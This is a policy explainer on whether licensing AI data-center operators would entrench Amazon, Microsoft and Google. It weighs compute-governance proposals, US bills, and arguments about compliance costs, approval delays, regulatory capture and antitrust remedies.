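# Would licensing AI data-center operators entrench the largest cloud companies?

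## What a data-center license would require, and of whom

An AI data center is a site that holds thousands of specialized chips, along with the power supply and cooling they need. AI companies use the chips' computing power, or compute, to train their models and run them for users. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would place duties on the operator, the company or institution that runs the site. The most demanding version would require an operator license, which is government permission, with conditions attached, to run or rent out compute above a set size.

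Critics expect the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to meet those conditions easily while smaller rivals struggle, so that a safety rule would protect the market leaders. No country appears to run the full scheme, so the evidence on all sides comes from draft rules, US licensing of chip exports and other industries, none of which fits the case exactly.

### Why regulators are interested in data centers

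Training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of chips working together, often for months. Few organizations can pay for that much hardware up front, so many AI developers (the companies that build models) rent it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal on what data-center operators can observe about their customers' computing. An operator bills for chip-hours, from which it can calculate how many operations a customer has run. Basic technical data on how the chips behave probably shows whether a job is training a model or serving one to users. The operator can learn both without opening the customer's code or data.

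An operator can notice that a customer is training something very large, but has little means of judging whether the result is dangerous. It cannot see what the customer trains on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer grants access. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" services will one day let customers prove such facts without revealing other information.

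A cloud company can also stop a customer's work at any moment by cutting off access. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, contrast this with export controls, since nobody can recall a chip or control what its owner does with it once it has left the country.

The leading developers and operators are often the same company or close partners, which complicates licensing. Google trains its models in its own data centers, and Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like a customer's, so that no company could escape the rules by declaring that it rents to no one.

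### The duties, from lightest to heaviest

The lightest requirement is registration, in which an operator tells the government that a site exists. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that lapsed without passing, would have required owners of very large data centers to report each site's location and the owner's name. It set the threshold at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a unit of AI compute, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold is about 100,000 H100s. The bill didn't specify the precision, and counting 8-bit operations would cut that number by about half. At full theoretical speed, a site at the threshold would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which the same bill began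 to regulate models. A university cluster of 1,000 H100s would have one percent of the threshold capacity.

The next duty is customer identification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, in which the operator checks and records who a customer is and who owns it, as banks do. The 2024 bill listed the customer's name, its internet address where applicable, the place of use and the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own the company. The duty covered only foreign customers, but the bill set no minimum size for operators, so anyone selling general-purpose cloud computing would have had to comply. The bill therefore had one duty that would have applied only to very large companies and another that would have applied to every cloud company in the market. How a scheme treats small operators depends a good deal on drafting choices like these. Egan and Heim would tie their scheme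 to the number of computing operations a customer uses, with a threshold high enough to exempt developers far from the frontier.

Operators already keep usage data for billing. The record-keeping duty would require them to keep it in a form that lets a regulator trace a model back to a real person or company after an incident. Operators would also have to report large training runs without waiting for a request. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, they would report any customer that matches a "high-risk" profile set by the government. A customer could try to avoid notice by splitting a training run among several operators, so Egan and Heim want operators to cooperate against evasion and ask the government to explain what information competitors may share under antitrust law.

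Security standards cover locks, guards, staff and networks, and aim to prevent theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Complying can require changes to the building and its staff, as well as any paperwork. Inspection lets the regulator compare an operator's reports with its machines. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither the US nor the European Union had developed practical inspection methods, such as randomized spot checks.

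Suspension, the last item, covers two powers. An operator can suspend a customer, for instance by refusing compute to a developer that lacks some required approval. Heim and colleagues call this enforcement and list it with security, record keeping and verification among the four roles that operators could play. A government could also suspend the operator or revoke its license. This second power is what gives operators a strong reason to meet the other duties, because a company that lost its license would lose the business.

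### Three things that resemble each other

Under an operator license, a company must get the regulator's approval before it opens a data center, and the regulator can refuse or later revoke that approval. Under a reporting duty, the operator can open first and file afterwards. If it fails to file, it pays a fine, but the site keeps running. The 2024 bill allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, but it contained no operator license in this sense. It combined registration and customer identification with a separate power to block dangerous models.

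The US government already grants and refuses export licenses, but these licenses cover shipments of controlled chips to foreign buyers. A company that buys its chips in the United States and runs them there does not need one. The US export rules of 2025 and 2026 put conditions on data centers abroad, so they show how officials choose among operators, though under a related scheme rather than a data-center license.

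### From the 2023 papers to the bills of late 2026

When licensing first entered the AI debate in 2023, it mostly meant licensing models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly called for it. Egan and Heim shifted attention to the companies that rent out the chips. Microsoft, itself one of the largest operators, had already proposed customer identification for compute, which may be relevant to the suspicion that the idea serves incumbents.

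President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, adopted part of the plan by directing the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department published a draft rule, with cost estimates, in January 2024. Heim and colleagues then argued for extending the duties to domestic customers at the frontier and for adding verification and enforcement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A Senate bill from that year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require the government to draft a plan for permanent oversight that includes licensing requirements. According to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*, the plan must also propose ways to monitor hardware and cloud inputs, which could lead to later scrutiny of operators.

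Three larger bills are now the leading AI proposals in Congress, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their common structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, tests for advanced models and a power to block dangerous ones. The duties it describes fall on developers.

The first is the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in July together with Rep. Lori Trahan. It regulates companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves most duties for the bigger ones. A "large" developer, for example, has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill would license the independent organizations that audit developers, and its definitions do not include data-center operators. A cloud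 company that only rents out chips would not meet the definition of a developer, though Google would be covered for the models it trains. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November revision added a federal floor for AI legislation and a new category of risk, from AI systems that improve themselves.

Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is a full licensing bill, but it covers models rather than data centers, and a developer would need approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

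The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating compute. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to observe limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models," which include compute. But the limits would bind developers, and the release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes requirements for "frontier labs" and mentions no duty for the companies that house them. MONITOR and SAFE probably do not require a license for every large data center in the country, because summaries and press releases would hardly omit one. Such documents can omit a minor reporting clause, however, so operators might still have some duties.

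The laws that have passed are state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the rules that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These rules, too, concern the developers of frontier models.

Members of Congress have proposed rules specifically for data centers, but for environmental reasons. Under a November bill from Reps. Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, the operator of any AI data center larger than 50 megawatts would have to file a yearly report on its environmental impact with the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A proposal from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would deny a tax break on new equipment to AI data centers that do not earn one of the top two grades of a green-building certificate.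 Beyer also sponsors a separate bill on frontier AI, the SAFE AI Act. As of early December 2026, the leading bills do not combine data-center rules with frontier-AI rules, and no bill in Congress would create the proposed operator license.

### The operators

The industry calls the few largest cloud companies hyperscalers. Microsoft, for example, rents out computing of every kind around the world, employs large legal and security departments and develops its own AI models. Heim and colleagues use "hyperscaler" more broadly, to include companies such as Meta, Oracle and Alibaba. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, the best known, started in cryptocurrency mining and now runs clusters big enough for frontier training. A neocloud of that size could cross almost any threshold that a hyperscaler crosses, but it has a much shorter history of dealing with regulators.

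Regional providers are smaller cloud or hosting companies that serve one country or region, such as Scaleway in France. Universities run clusters for their own researchers and often for outsiders. The University of Texas at Austin operates a supercomputing center that serves scientists across the United States. A typical site of either kind has far fewer than 100,000 H100s. A customer-identification rule with no minimum size could still cover both, though for a university this would depend on whether the rule counted outside researchers as customers.

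### What would count as entrenchment

Entrenchment here means a lasting rise in the hyperscalers' share of compute, or in the barriers to challenging them, compared with a world without a license. The comparison matters because the market was concentrated before anyone proposed licensing it. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers when Heim and colleagues wrote.

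Suppose the hyperscalers hold 60 percent of rented AI compute today and 66 percent five years after a license begins. The license accounts for one percentage point of their share if they would have reached 65 percent without it, but sixteen points if neoclouds would otherwise have reduced their share to 50 percent. A license could also entrench the hyperscalers while their share falls, if it would have fallen further without the license. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the license, much of the argument relies on analogies and estimates.

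Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect on competition because the duties would apply only to operators able to host very large computing jobs and to customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That inference is reasonable for a narrow scheme, but it no longer applies if legislators write a broad one.

People who disagree about entrenchment tend to disagree about four questions. The first is how large compliance costs are, and how much of them an operator must pay regardless of how many customers it has. The second is whether the need for chips, electricity and capital already keeps out so many challengers that a license would hardly matter. The third is whom a regulator would approve, and how quickly, when choosing between a company it knows well and one it doesn't know. The fourth is whether lighter duties or publicly funded computing could compensate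 small operators if the burden does fall harder on them.

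## The case that licensing would entrench the hyperscalers

The case against an operator license rests on six mechanisms. Compliance would cost small firms more in proportion to their size, vague standards would leave them unsure how to comply, and the need for official approval would slow their growth. Incumbents would help write the rules. Customers and lenders would prefer operators that seem certain to keep a license, and reporting duties might show a hyperscaler what rival AI developers are training on its machines. But any of these could also make computing more expensive for everyone without changing market shares.

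Few of the critics wrote specifically about data centers. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), attacked proposals for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examined licenses for models and their developers. The small providers' argument comes from the i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response to the Commerce Department's draft rule on customer identification. That rule would have applied to cloud companies but would not have required them to be licensed. Applying any of these arguments to an operator license therefore requires some extrapolation.

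The coalition also has an incentive to predict high costs, since it is a trade group opposing the rule on behalf of web hosts, data centers and domain registries, most of them small or medium-sized. Its main competitive worry was that customers would leave American companies for foreign ones. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, makes a similar prediction in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), mostly on privacy grounds. American providers of every size could lose customers this way, so this objection has little bearing on entrenchment.

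### Fixed costs

A company that must identify its customers needs software to collect documents, secure storage for them and staff to handle doubtful cases. Much of this costs the same for a thousand customers as for a million. The i2Coalition argued that smaller providers lack the legal, compliance and engineering staff of their larger competitors, and one member estimated that a small company would need more than $1 million to set up a program. Guha and colleagues expect licensing to have the same effect among AI developers, where established companies would bear the cost more easily and the market would become more concentrated.

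A $1 million cost would equal a tenth of a year's revenue for a hosting company that takes in $10 million. For CoreWeave, whose 2024 revenue Fortune (2025) put at $1.92 billion, it would be about 0.05 percent. CoreWeave would also have few large customers to check, since Microsoft alone supplied 62 percent of that revenue and one other company supplied 15 percent. Customer identification would therefore burden small hosts but barely affect CoreWeave, the neocloud best known for challenging the hyperscalers. Heavier duties could burden CoreWeave too, particularly if a security standard forced it to rebuild its sites.

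Even where the cost drives small hosts to raise prices or close, the hyperscalers gain only if those hosts' customers move to them, and the customers might choose a mid-sized cloud instead. Many of these customers run websites or ordinary business software, so widespread closures could concentrate the hosting market while leaving shares of AI compute almost unchanged.

### Vague standards

The Commerce Department's draft let each provider design its own "risk-based" identification program and defined the term as "an appropriate assessment of the relevant risks." The i2Coalition objected that no provider could tell from this definition which checks a given risk required. The draft did not specify, for instance, what information would establish that a customer was American, even for a service with very little computing power. A provider that guessed wrong risked a civil penalty of up to $250,000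 per violation.

It was also unclear who had to comply. The department's lowest estimate was 25 companies, but another part of its analysis started from roughly 1,800 telecommunications resellers, and the coalition pointed to a census category with more than 17,000 businesses. The department planned to later publish the technical conditions that would determine which AI models triggered a report.

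The coalition predicted that providers with enough resources would read the rule cautiously and check everybody, while those without enough resources, mostly small and medium-sized businesses, would operate under "constant legal uncertainty." Some of those businesses would presumably stop offering the affected services to avoid the risk.

CoreWeave (2025) made a related complaint in a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, listing changing export controls, energy policies and differing state AI laws among the uncertainties that "disproportionately affect newer entrants." It was not discussing a license, but its complaint suggests that regulatory uncertainty can worry even a large neocloud. CoreWeave had more than 250,000 AI chips in 32 data centers at the end of 2024, so it could easily afford the paperwork.

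Vague rules don't automatically favor the largest companies, though. If a hyperscaler responds by demanding identity documents from everyone, customers who dislike that may move to a small host that asks for less. The hyperscalers benefit if they know better than others what the regulator wants, or can more easily afford the penalty for getting it wrong. Both seem likely, because a company that deals with the regulator every week can ask, and a $250,000 penalty that might close a small host is trivial to Amazon. But this advantage would last only while the rules stayed vague. The coalition itself asked for safe harbors, which are specified steps that would guarantee compliance, and these would remove much of the problem.

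### Approval takes time

The draft rule included an exemption that resembled a license on a small scale. A provider could avoid having to identify its customers if it ran an anti-abuse program that the department found adequate. The i2Coalition complained that the department set no timetable for decisions, did not explain when it might withdraw an exemption and kept "unfettered discretion". A provider would have to pay for the program before learning whether it qualified.

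Guha and colleagues doubt that a licensing agency could easily hire and keep enough technical staff, and they expect applications and renewals to strain the agency. They also ask how large a change to a licensed AI model must be before its developer has to apply again. An agency that licensed data centers would face the same question whenever an operator added a building or replaced its chips.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a later essay that returns to the 2023 R Street argument, argues that big firms can hire lawyers and lobbyists and survive delays, while startups and university labs cannot. It quotes a February 2025 speech in which Vice President JD Vance said that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents." The essay is about approving models, but delay may matter even more for data centers, because operators have money tied up in chips that newer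 ones soon outperform. CoreWeave says training performance rose fourfold between two generations of Nvidia chips about two years apart. A chip that sat idle for six months would be unused for a quarter of that interval.

Licensing delays can shift market share even if the regulator treats everyone alike, because they set back fast-growing challengers far more than slow-growing incumbents. CoreWeave went from ten data centers to 32 in about a year, and from some 53,000 chips to more than 250,000. If each site had needed its own license, the company would have needed 22 approvals in that time. Suppose every operator's new capacity arrived six months late. At a steady pace of growth, a company expanding by 20 percent a year would end the year about 9 percent smaller than planned, while one adding chips as fast as CoreWeave did would end it at less than half its planned size.

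This is probably the most serious of the six mechanisms for neoclouds, because it doesn't depend on their being small or on officials favoring anyone. But it matters only if the license is what delays a site. If an operator can apply while it waits for electricity and chips, and the regulator decides before they arrive, the license adds no delay. Hyperscalers that are expanding quickly would also lose more than the 20 percent example suggests.

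Hyperscalers could gain a further advantage if officials have discretion over licenses and are quicker to approve companies they already know. A hyperscaler with government contracts and a long compliance record is easier to assess than a company that was mining cryptocurrency a few years ago. Whether officials would favor familiar companies depends on the law's criteria and on whether rejected applicants can appeal.

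### Incumbents help write the rules

Regulatory capture is the tendency of regulation to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes it to industry groups having more resources than the public and caring more about the details of a law. The risk is greater where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI. Thierer and Chilson see the greatest risk in agencies that oversee a single industry, because agency and industry share an interest in not being disrupted. They argue that incumbents who help design the first rules benefit from raising their rivals' costs.

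The technology industry has access to Congress. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that participants in the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the industry. But access doesn't guarantee that the industry gets the laws it wants, and Congress has passed no AI licensing law since those hearings. Companies within the industry also have opposed interests. A hyperscaler, a neocloud and an AI developer that rents from both would each want a different license.

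The best-known evidence critics cite is Microsoft's May 2023 paper *Governing AI*, which proposed licensing highly capable models and, to help enforce those licenses, the operators of the data centers that host the models. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture," and might have to report computing use that looked like a large training run. Microsoft also offered to help governments decide which models to cover and what a licensee must do. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) asks whether such a scheme would bring stronger scrutiny or "tip the scales in favor of incumbents." Microsoft had anticipated the objection, saying that developers could choose among several licensed vendors and could qualify to run their own data centers. The proposal is little evidence of motive, because a company might make it to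 gain protection from rivals, out of sincere worry about misuse, or, as may well be true of Microsoft, for both reasons. Microsoft's position on the detailed conditions would be more informative, for example whether it backed a standard that only a hyperscaler could meet, but the 2023 paper left those conditions for later.

Some evidence also weighs against the capture story. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which itself opposes a central AI regulator, notes that technology companies in recent decades have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors and have more often exploited existing rules. The hyperscalers would also not be the only companies lobbying, since small providers can organize. The i2Coalition joined a letter from several industry associations against the 2024 draft, and CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* still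 describes the rule as a proposal that the company is monitoring. The coalition may have had little to do with the rule remaining a proposal, since President Trump revoked one of the two orders behind it.

Capture would raise the hyperscalers' share only if their influence produced a requirement that is unnecessary for safety and hurts rivals more than it hurts them. A minimum number of years in business would be suspect, because it would exclude new operators however secure their sites were. Critics have also alleged capture in the January 2025 export rule, whose actual conditions can be examined.

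### Customers and lenders look for certainty

A license that the government can revoke is a risk to everyone who depends on the operator. In its paper, Microsoft proposed requiring developers of powerful models to "know the cloud" they used, which in practice meant running those models only in licensed data centers. Under such a rule, an operator that lost its license would also lose its customers who develop such models. They would have to move their work at short notice and might not find capacity elsewhere.

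The risk of losing a license would hurt neoclouds more than hyperscalers, though the critics say little about this. OpenAI has committed to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to CoreWeave's annual report. A customer signing for that long would want to know whether the operator would still have a license in the final year. So would a lender, because CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from a few customers and would still owe money on its chips and buildings if they had to leave. A hyperscaler could fall back on income from software, advertising or retail.

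Licensing could therefore hurt a neocloud even if the regulator never revoked a license. Lenders might charge the neocloud higher interest, and customers might demand a discount or the right to leave early. Hyperscalers would face less of this pressure if lenders and customers believed that no government would close a company whose cloud serves hospitals and public agencies. That belief would be reasonable, though nobody has tested it on an AI license.

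Licensing would give customers a reason to switch from a neocloud to a hyperscaler only if they thought the neocloud was more likely to lose its license. Neoclouds have some ways to reassure them. CoreWeave (2026), for example, tells investors that it aligns its security programs with SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, two widely used standards, and that it uses outside assessors. Customers might therefore think it fairly likely to keep a license with similar requirements. A regional provider with no such record would find it harder to reassure them.

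Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024. If Microsoft responded to a license by renting less from CoreWeave and building more of its own sites, its share of chips owned would rise, but its share of chips controlled, including rented ones, might hardly change. CoreWeave would be worse off however analysts count the chips.

### Seeing what rivals train

Several hyperscalers compete with their own customers in developing AI models, so a duty to report large training runs could force a developer to tell a competitor about its plans.

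The i2Coalition's comments come closest to this argument when they discuss resellers, companies that buy cloud capacity and sell it under their own name. The draft rule required both the reseller and the underlying provider to identify customers. Often only the reseller knows who they are, and it guards the list as a valuable asset. A small AI cloud that resold a hyperscaler's capacity might have to give the hyperscaler its customer list, and the hyperscaler could then approach those customers directly and gain market share.

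How much a reporting rule would reveal to an operator about its rivals' training runs depends largely on what the operator can already see. If it can already recognize a large training run, as Heim and colleagues believe, it would learn little from reporting the run to the government. The i2Coalition maintains that providers cannot monitor what customers run and would have to rely on customers to declare their training runs. In that case, the rule would give operators information they don't now get from developers. The exposure would be worse if developers had to give notice in advance, because the operator would then learn of a rival's model before training began.

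A competitor benefits from this only if the information reaches the people who build its models. A law could forbid that, or let developers report directly to the regulator so that the operator never sees the details. Without such protection, a developer worried about secrecy has a reason to rent from a neocloud that builds no competing models. Reporting duties could strengthen a hyperscaler as an AI developer while driving away customers for its compute.

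## The cases that licensing is harmless, worth its cost or a check on the hyperscalers

Some researchers who favor supervising compute expect the burden of a license to be too small to shift the market. Another argument is that some concentration is acceptable because a government can watch a few operators more easily than hundreds. Antitrust scholars and advocates want to regulate cloud companies, which they consider too powerful already, and their proposals could turn a license into a constraint on the hyperscalers.

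### Small beside the cost of the chips

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed checking only customers whose computing use reached roughly the amount needed to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By one estimate, that training had cost $50 million. Only a handful of models had needed as much computing power, and the operators that could supply it were companies like Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, which could all afford a compliance department.

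These operators would also have little new to do. A customer that wants thousands of chips normally negotiates with a sales team, so the operator already knows who it is and may have checked that it can pay. The customer has its ownership papers ready because its bank asked for them. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because most customers use far more or far less computing than the threshold. One i2Coalition member estimated that an identification program would cost a small company $1 million, which is about 2 percent of the bill for one such training run and an even smaller share of what the operator spent on its chips.

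For customers of this size the argument is sound, but few people have tested it. Egan and Heim were also lead authors on *Governing Through the Cloud*, so the two papers are not independent, and neither measured an effect on competition. In that paper, Heim and colleagues predict a limited effect only in a footnote and leave the detailed analysis to others. They later warn that more requirements could keep smaller companies out and risk "intensifying power concentration among hyperscalers." They hope clear laws and open-source verification tools would reduce the problem.

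The prediction and the warning are consistent only if the rules stay narrow, and there are several reasons to expect them to widen. When Egan and Heim wrote, the computing used to train leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, a developer using an eighth of the threshold would reach it in 18 months to three years. More efficient training methods could also reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, and the government might lower the threshold to cover it. Heim and colleagues think regulators may need information on customers below the threshold too, to find developers that divide a training run among several operators. Egan and Heim suggest light identity checks on cloud customers generally and thorough checks on the largest. The small hosting companies that the i2Coalition represents would then have to comply.

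A bigger gap in the argument is that both papers consider the cost of carrying out duties but not the wait for permission, which is the critics' most serious complaint about a license. Egan and Heim's scheme would not stop an operator from opening a site. Heim and colleagues mention licensing operators as one possibility, by analogy with critical infrastructure, but do not estimate how it would affect the market. A neocloud that can easily pay for identity checks could still lose half a year's growth while it waits for approval.

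If a license took effect, operators' behavior would help show whether it entrenched the largest cloud companies. Supporters of the small-effect view should abandon it if neoclouds began building clusters just under the threshold, or if they had sites where chips and power were in place and only a license was missing. Critics should change their minds if challengers kept crossing the threshold as quickly as before.

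### Fewer companies to supervise

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts a concentrated supply chain among the four properties that make compute easier to govern than other inputs to AI. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips, and a few large providers dominated cloud computing. This is an observation about what governments can do with the existing market, not a recommendation to concentrate it further.

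Outright defenses of concentration are rare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes close by proposing a US-led project of companies and allied governments. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to this project first, and perhaps eventually only to it. The paper acknowledges that going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" would concentrate power further. But this concentration would be among AI developers, and a single developer could still rent from several cloud companies.

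The best practical reason to prefer few operators is that it makes evading reporting rules harder. Suppose reporting begins at 10^26 operations and a developer wants to train a model that takes ten times as many. To avoid being reported, it would have to split the work among more than ten operators, and Heim and colleagues doubt that it could find that many with enough chips. Each challenger that grows large enough to take a share makes evasion a little easier. But operators could get much of the same protection by sharing information about customers, and splitting a run is inefficient anyway because large-scale training works best on chips in one place.

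Heim and colleagues add that a regulator can reach several developers through each operator, and that there are far fewer operators able to host frontier work than there are banks. The comparison with banks also suggests that a regulator could supervise more operators. FinCEN, the US Treasury office that enforces identity checks against money laundering, received $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, according to Egan and Heim. With help from other regulators, it oversees thousands of financial companies. An agency with a fraction of that budget could presumably supervise thirty data-center operators instead of five. Willingness to enforce the rules may matter more than the number of operators. US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and compliance stayed low until they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

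A government may also care about the nationality of the operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 775 data-center projects outside the United States and concludes that operators give Washington a way to regulate chips already installed abroad, which complements its export controls on new ones. Other countries have reason to worry about this finding, since a foreign government may have power over data centers on their soil. Washington's advantage comes from the operator being American, so a CoreWeave site in Europe would provide it as well as an Amazon site would.

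Depending on a few companies carries its own risks. In October 2025, human error caused outages at both Amazon's cloud and Microsoft's. Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Amazon's outage took down WhatsApp, Signal and Reddit and kept some people out of their bank accounts, while Microsoft's took down the websites of Alaska Airlines and Costco. Both outages involved ordinary cloud services, so they are weak evidence about AI training. But they illustrate why a regulator would hesitate to suspend a hyperscaler's license, and supervision is less effective when the company knows that.

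Official approval doesn't guarantee close supervision either. The US government vets cloud services for federal agencies through FedRAMP. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) cites ProPublica's discovery that Microsoft had used staff in China for nearly a decade to support an approved product whose customers included the Defense Department.

Heim and colleagues also warn that their own scheme is open to collusion, because it relies on the operator to check what the developer reports. If a developer reported a training run just under the threshold when the run was actually 20 percent over it, an independent operator's billing records would expose the difference. But an operator that owns part of the developer profits from the developer's rapid progress, which gives the two companies "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting." Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI,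 and all three hyperscalers have invested in Anthropic.

Heim and colleagues suggest several remedies, including outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and eventually rules that keep operators and customers sufficiently independent of each other, possibly as a condition of an operating license. They would also consider limiting the partnerships. Replacing hyperscalers with neoclouds would not automatically solve the problem, since Nvidia has invested in both the neocloud CoreWeave and OpenAI.

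Inspectors could gauge how serious the risk of collusion is by checking companies' reports against their actual machines. Collusion would be much less of a worry if linked companies underreported no more often than unrelated ones. If they underreported more often, people who now welcome a small number of operators should change their minds, because nearly all of the largest operators have such links.

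### Duties that would restrain the hyperscalers

Antitrust writers want to use regulation to open the cloud market. Ramzanali's 2025 blueprint for Congress, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, combines customer identification with several duties meant to increase competition. It draws on Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which takes its tools from the law of railroads, telephone networks and utilities.

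Ramzanali observes that cloud companies face no entry restriction today, but he does not propose an operator license. He would write the duties directly into a statute, so making them license conditions extrapolates from his proposal. There are precedents for such conditions, including the limits on foreign ownership that broadcast licenses and bank charters often carry.

#### Equal access

An equal-access duty requires an operator to serve every lawful customer on reasonable terms and to give similar customers the same price and quality. Congress imposed such duties on railroads in 1887. Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, report that Standard Oil had been getting secret rebates of up to 50 percent while farmers and small businesses paid the full rate. Ramzanali would ban cloud companies from offering free credits and discounts for committed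 spending, require them to disclose their pricing policies, and forbid them to favor preferred customers when supply is short. A startup would then pay the same price as a similar rival and wait in the same queue for chips.

However, the ban on discounts might hurt the hyperscalers' challengers. Ramzanali's sample bill sets no minimum size, so it would cover neoclouds too. If regulators treated a lower price for a long commitment as a forbidden discount, CoreWeave might lose the large contracts it depends on.

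Equal access can also conflict with safety rules. A license that required operators to refuse risky customers would give a hyperscaler a respectable excuse to turn away a competitor. To prevent this, the regulator would need to define "risky" itself or hear appeals quickly.

#### Limits on favoring its own AI products

A company that rents out chips and also sells AI models can favor its own models. A limit on such self-preferencing would require Google's cloud, for example, to offer outside developers the same chips at the same price that it offers the team building Gemini, Google's AI model.

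Charging outside developers the same price as the operator's own teams may not be enough. Suppose a chip-hour costs Google $1 to provide and the posted price is $3. When Google's own team pays $3, the $2 margin stays within the company, so Google can sell its AI services at a price that an outside developer paying $3 cannot match. Regulators could cap the price, as they have for some utilities, but they would need to know the operator's costs.

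Existing antitrust law offers little help here. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a 2009 Supreme Court case in which internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no duty to deal with them, but a license condition could create that duty.

Enforcement would be difficult. Regulators would have to audit prices and service quality across a large catalog (Amazon's cloud lists 356 products) or wait for complaints. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on.

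#### Separating clouds from AI models

For that reason, Narechania and Sitaraman consider separation easier to administer. It bars a company from owning both businesses, so the regulator can check ownership instead of watching thousands of transactions. In 1906 Congress used a similar rule to stop railroads from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake. Ramzanali would draw the line between renting out computing and selling the AI models and software that depend on it. Amazon would have to divest its cloud business, and the two companies could not share staff or board members. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes a narrower version that would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

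Ramzanali's version has a large exemption for computing that a company uses only itself. He acknowledges that a company like Meta could keep building data centers for its own models. A hyperscaler might respond by selling its rental business and keeping many of its AI chips, which would leave outside developers with fewer chips to rent, at least for a time. Heim and colleagues want safety rules to cover internal use, so a license that served both purposes would need a different scope for each.

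Separation could also sacrifice efficiencies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that integration can lower transaction costs and make a company's services work together. Because of such efficiencies, Narechania and Sitaraman would leave chip design and cloud computing under common ownership for now. The benefit of common ownership is less clear for clouds and models. Tyagi (2026), in *Cloud sovereignty and contestability*, describes how Microsoft and OpenAI, two separate companies, together designed a system of thousands of chips for training. Contracts can evidently achieve some of what a merger would. But Microsoft also invested in OpenAI, and a strict separation rule might forbid such investments.

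#### Easy switching

Ramzanali would place two duties on operators to make switching easier. A portability duty would let a customer move all its data to another provider within a reasonable time and without paying the old provider a fee. An interoperability duty would let a customer use several providers at once. His example is a life-science company that keeps its main systems with Amazon, analyzes business data on Microsoft's cloud, trains a model on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and runs it on Google's cloud. Operators would have to build the necessary connections at their own expense and use open standards where these exist.

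This duty would probably help neoclouds more directly than the other three, because a customer could try a neocloud without leaving Amazon. But fees and file formats are only part of what keeps customers with a provider. Customers have also trained their staff and set up their security procedures around that provider, and no rule can transfer that work to another one.

A government can require all this without licensing anyone. Tyagi examines how far the European Union's Data Act and Digital Markets Act can make it easier for customers to switch clouds.

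#### Clouds as public utilities

Nie and colleagues propose that state utility commissions, which oversee electricity and water companies, enforce transparent prices, equal treatment and interoperability. They argue that computing suits this model because providers can meter it and offer every customer the same service.

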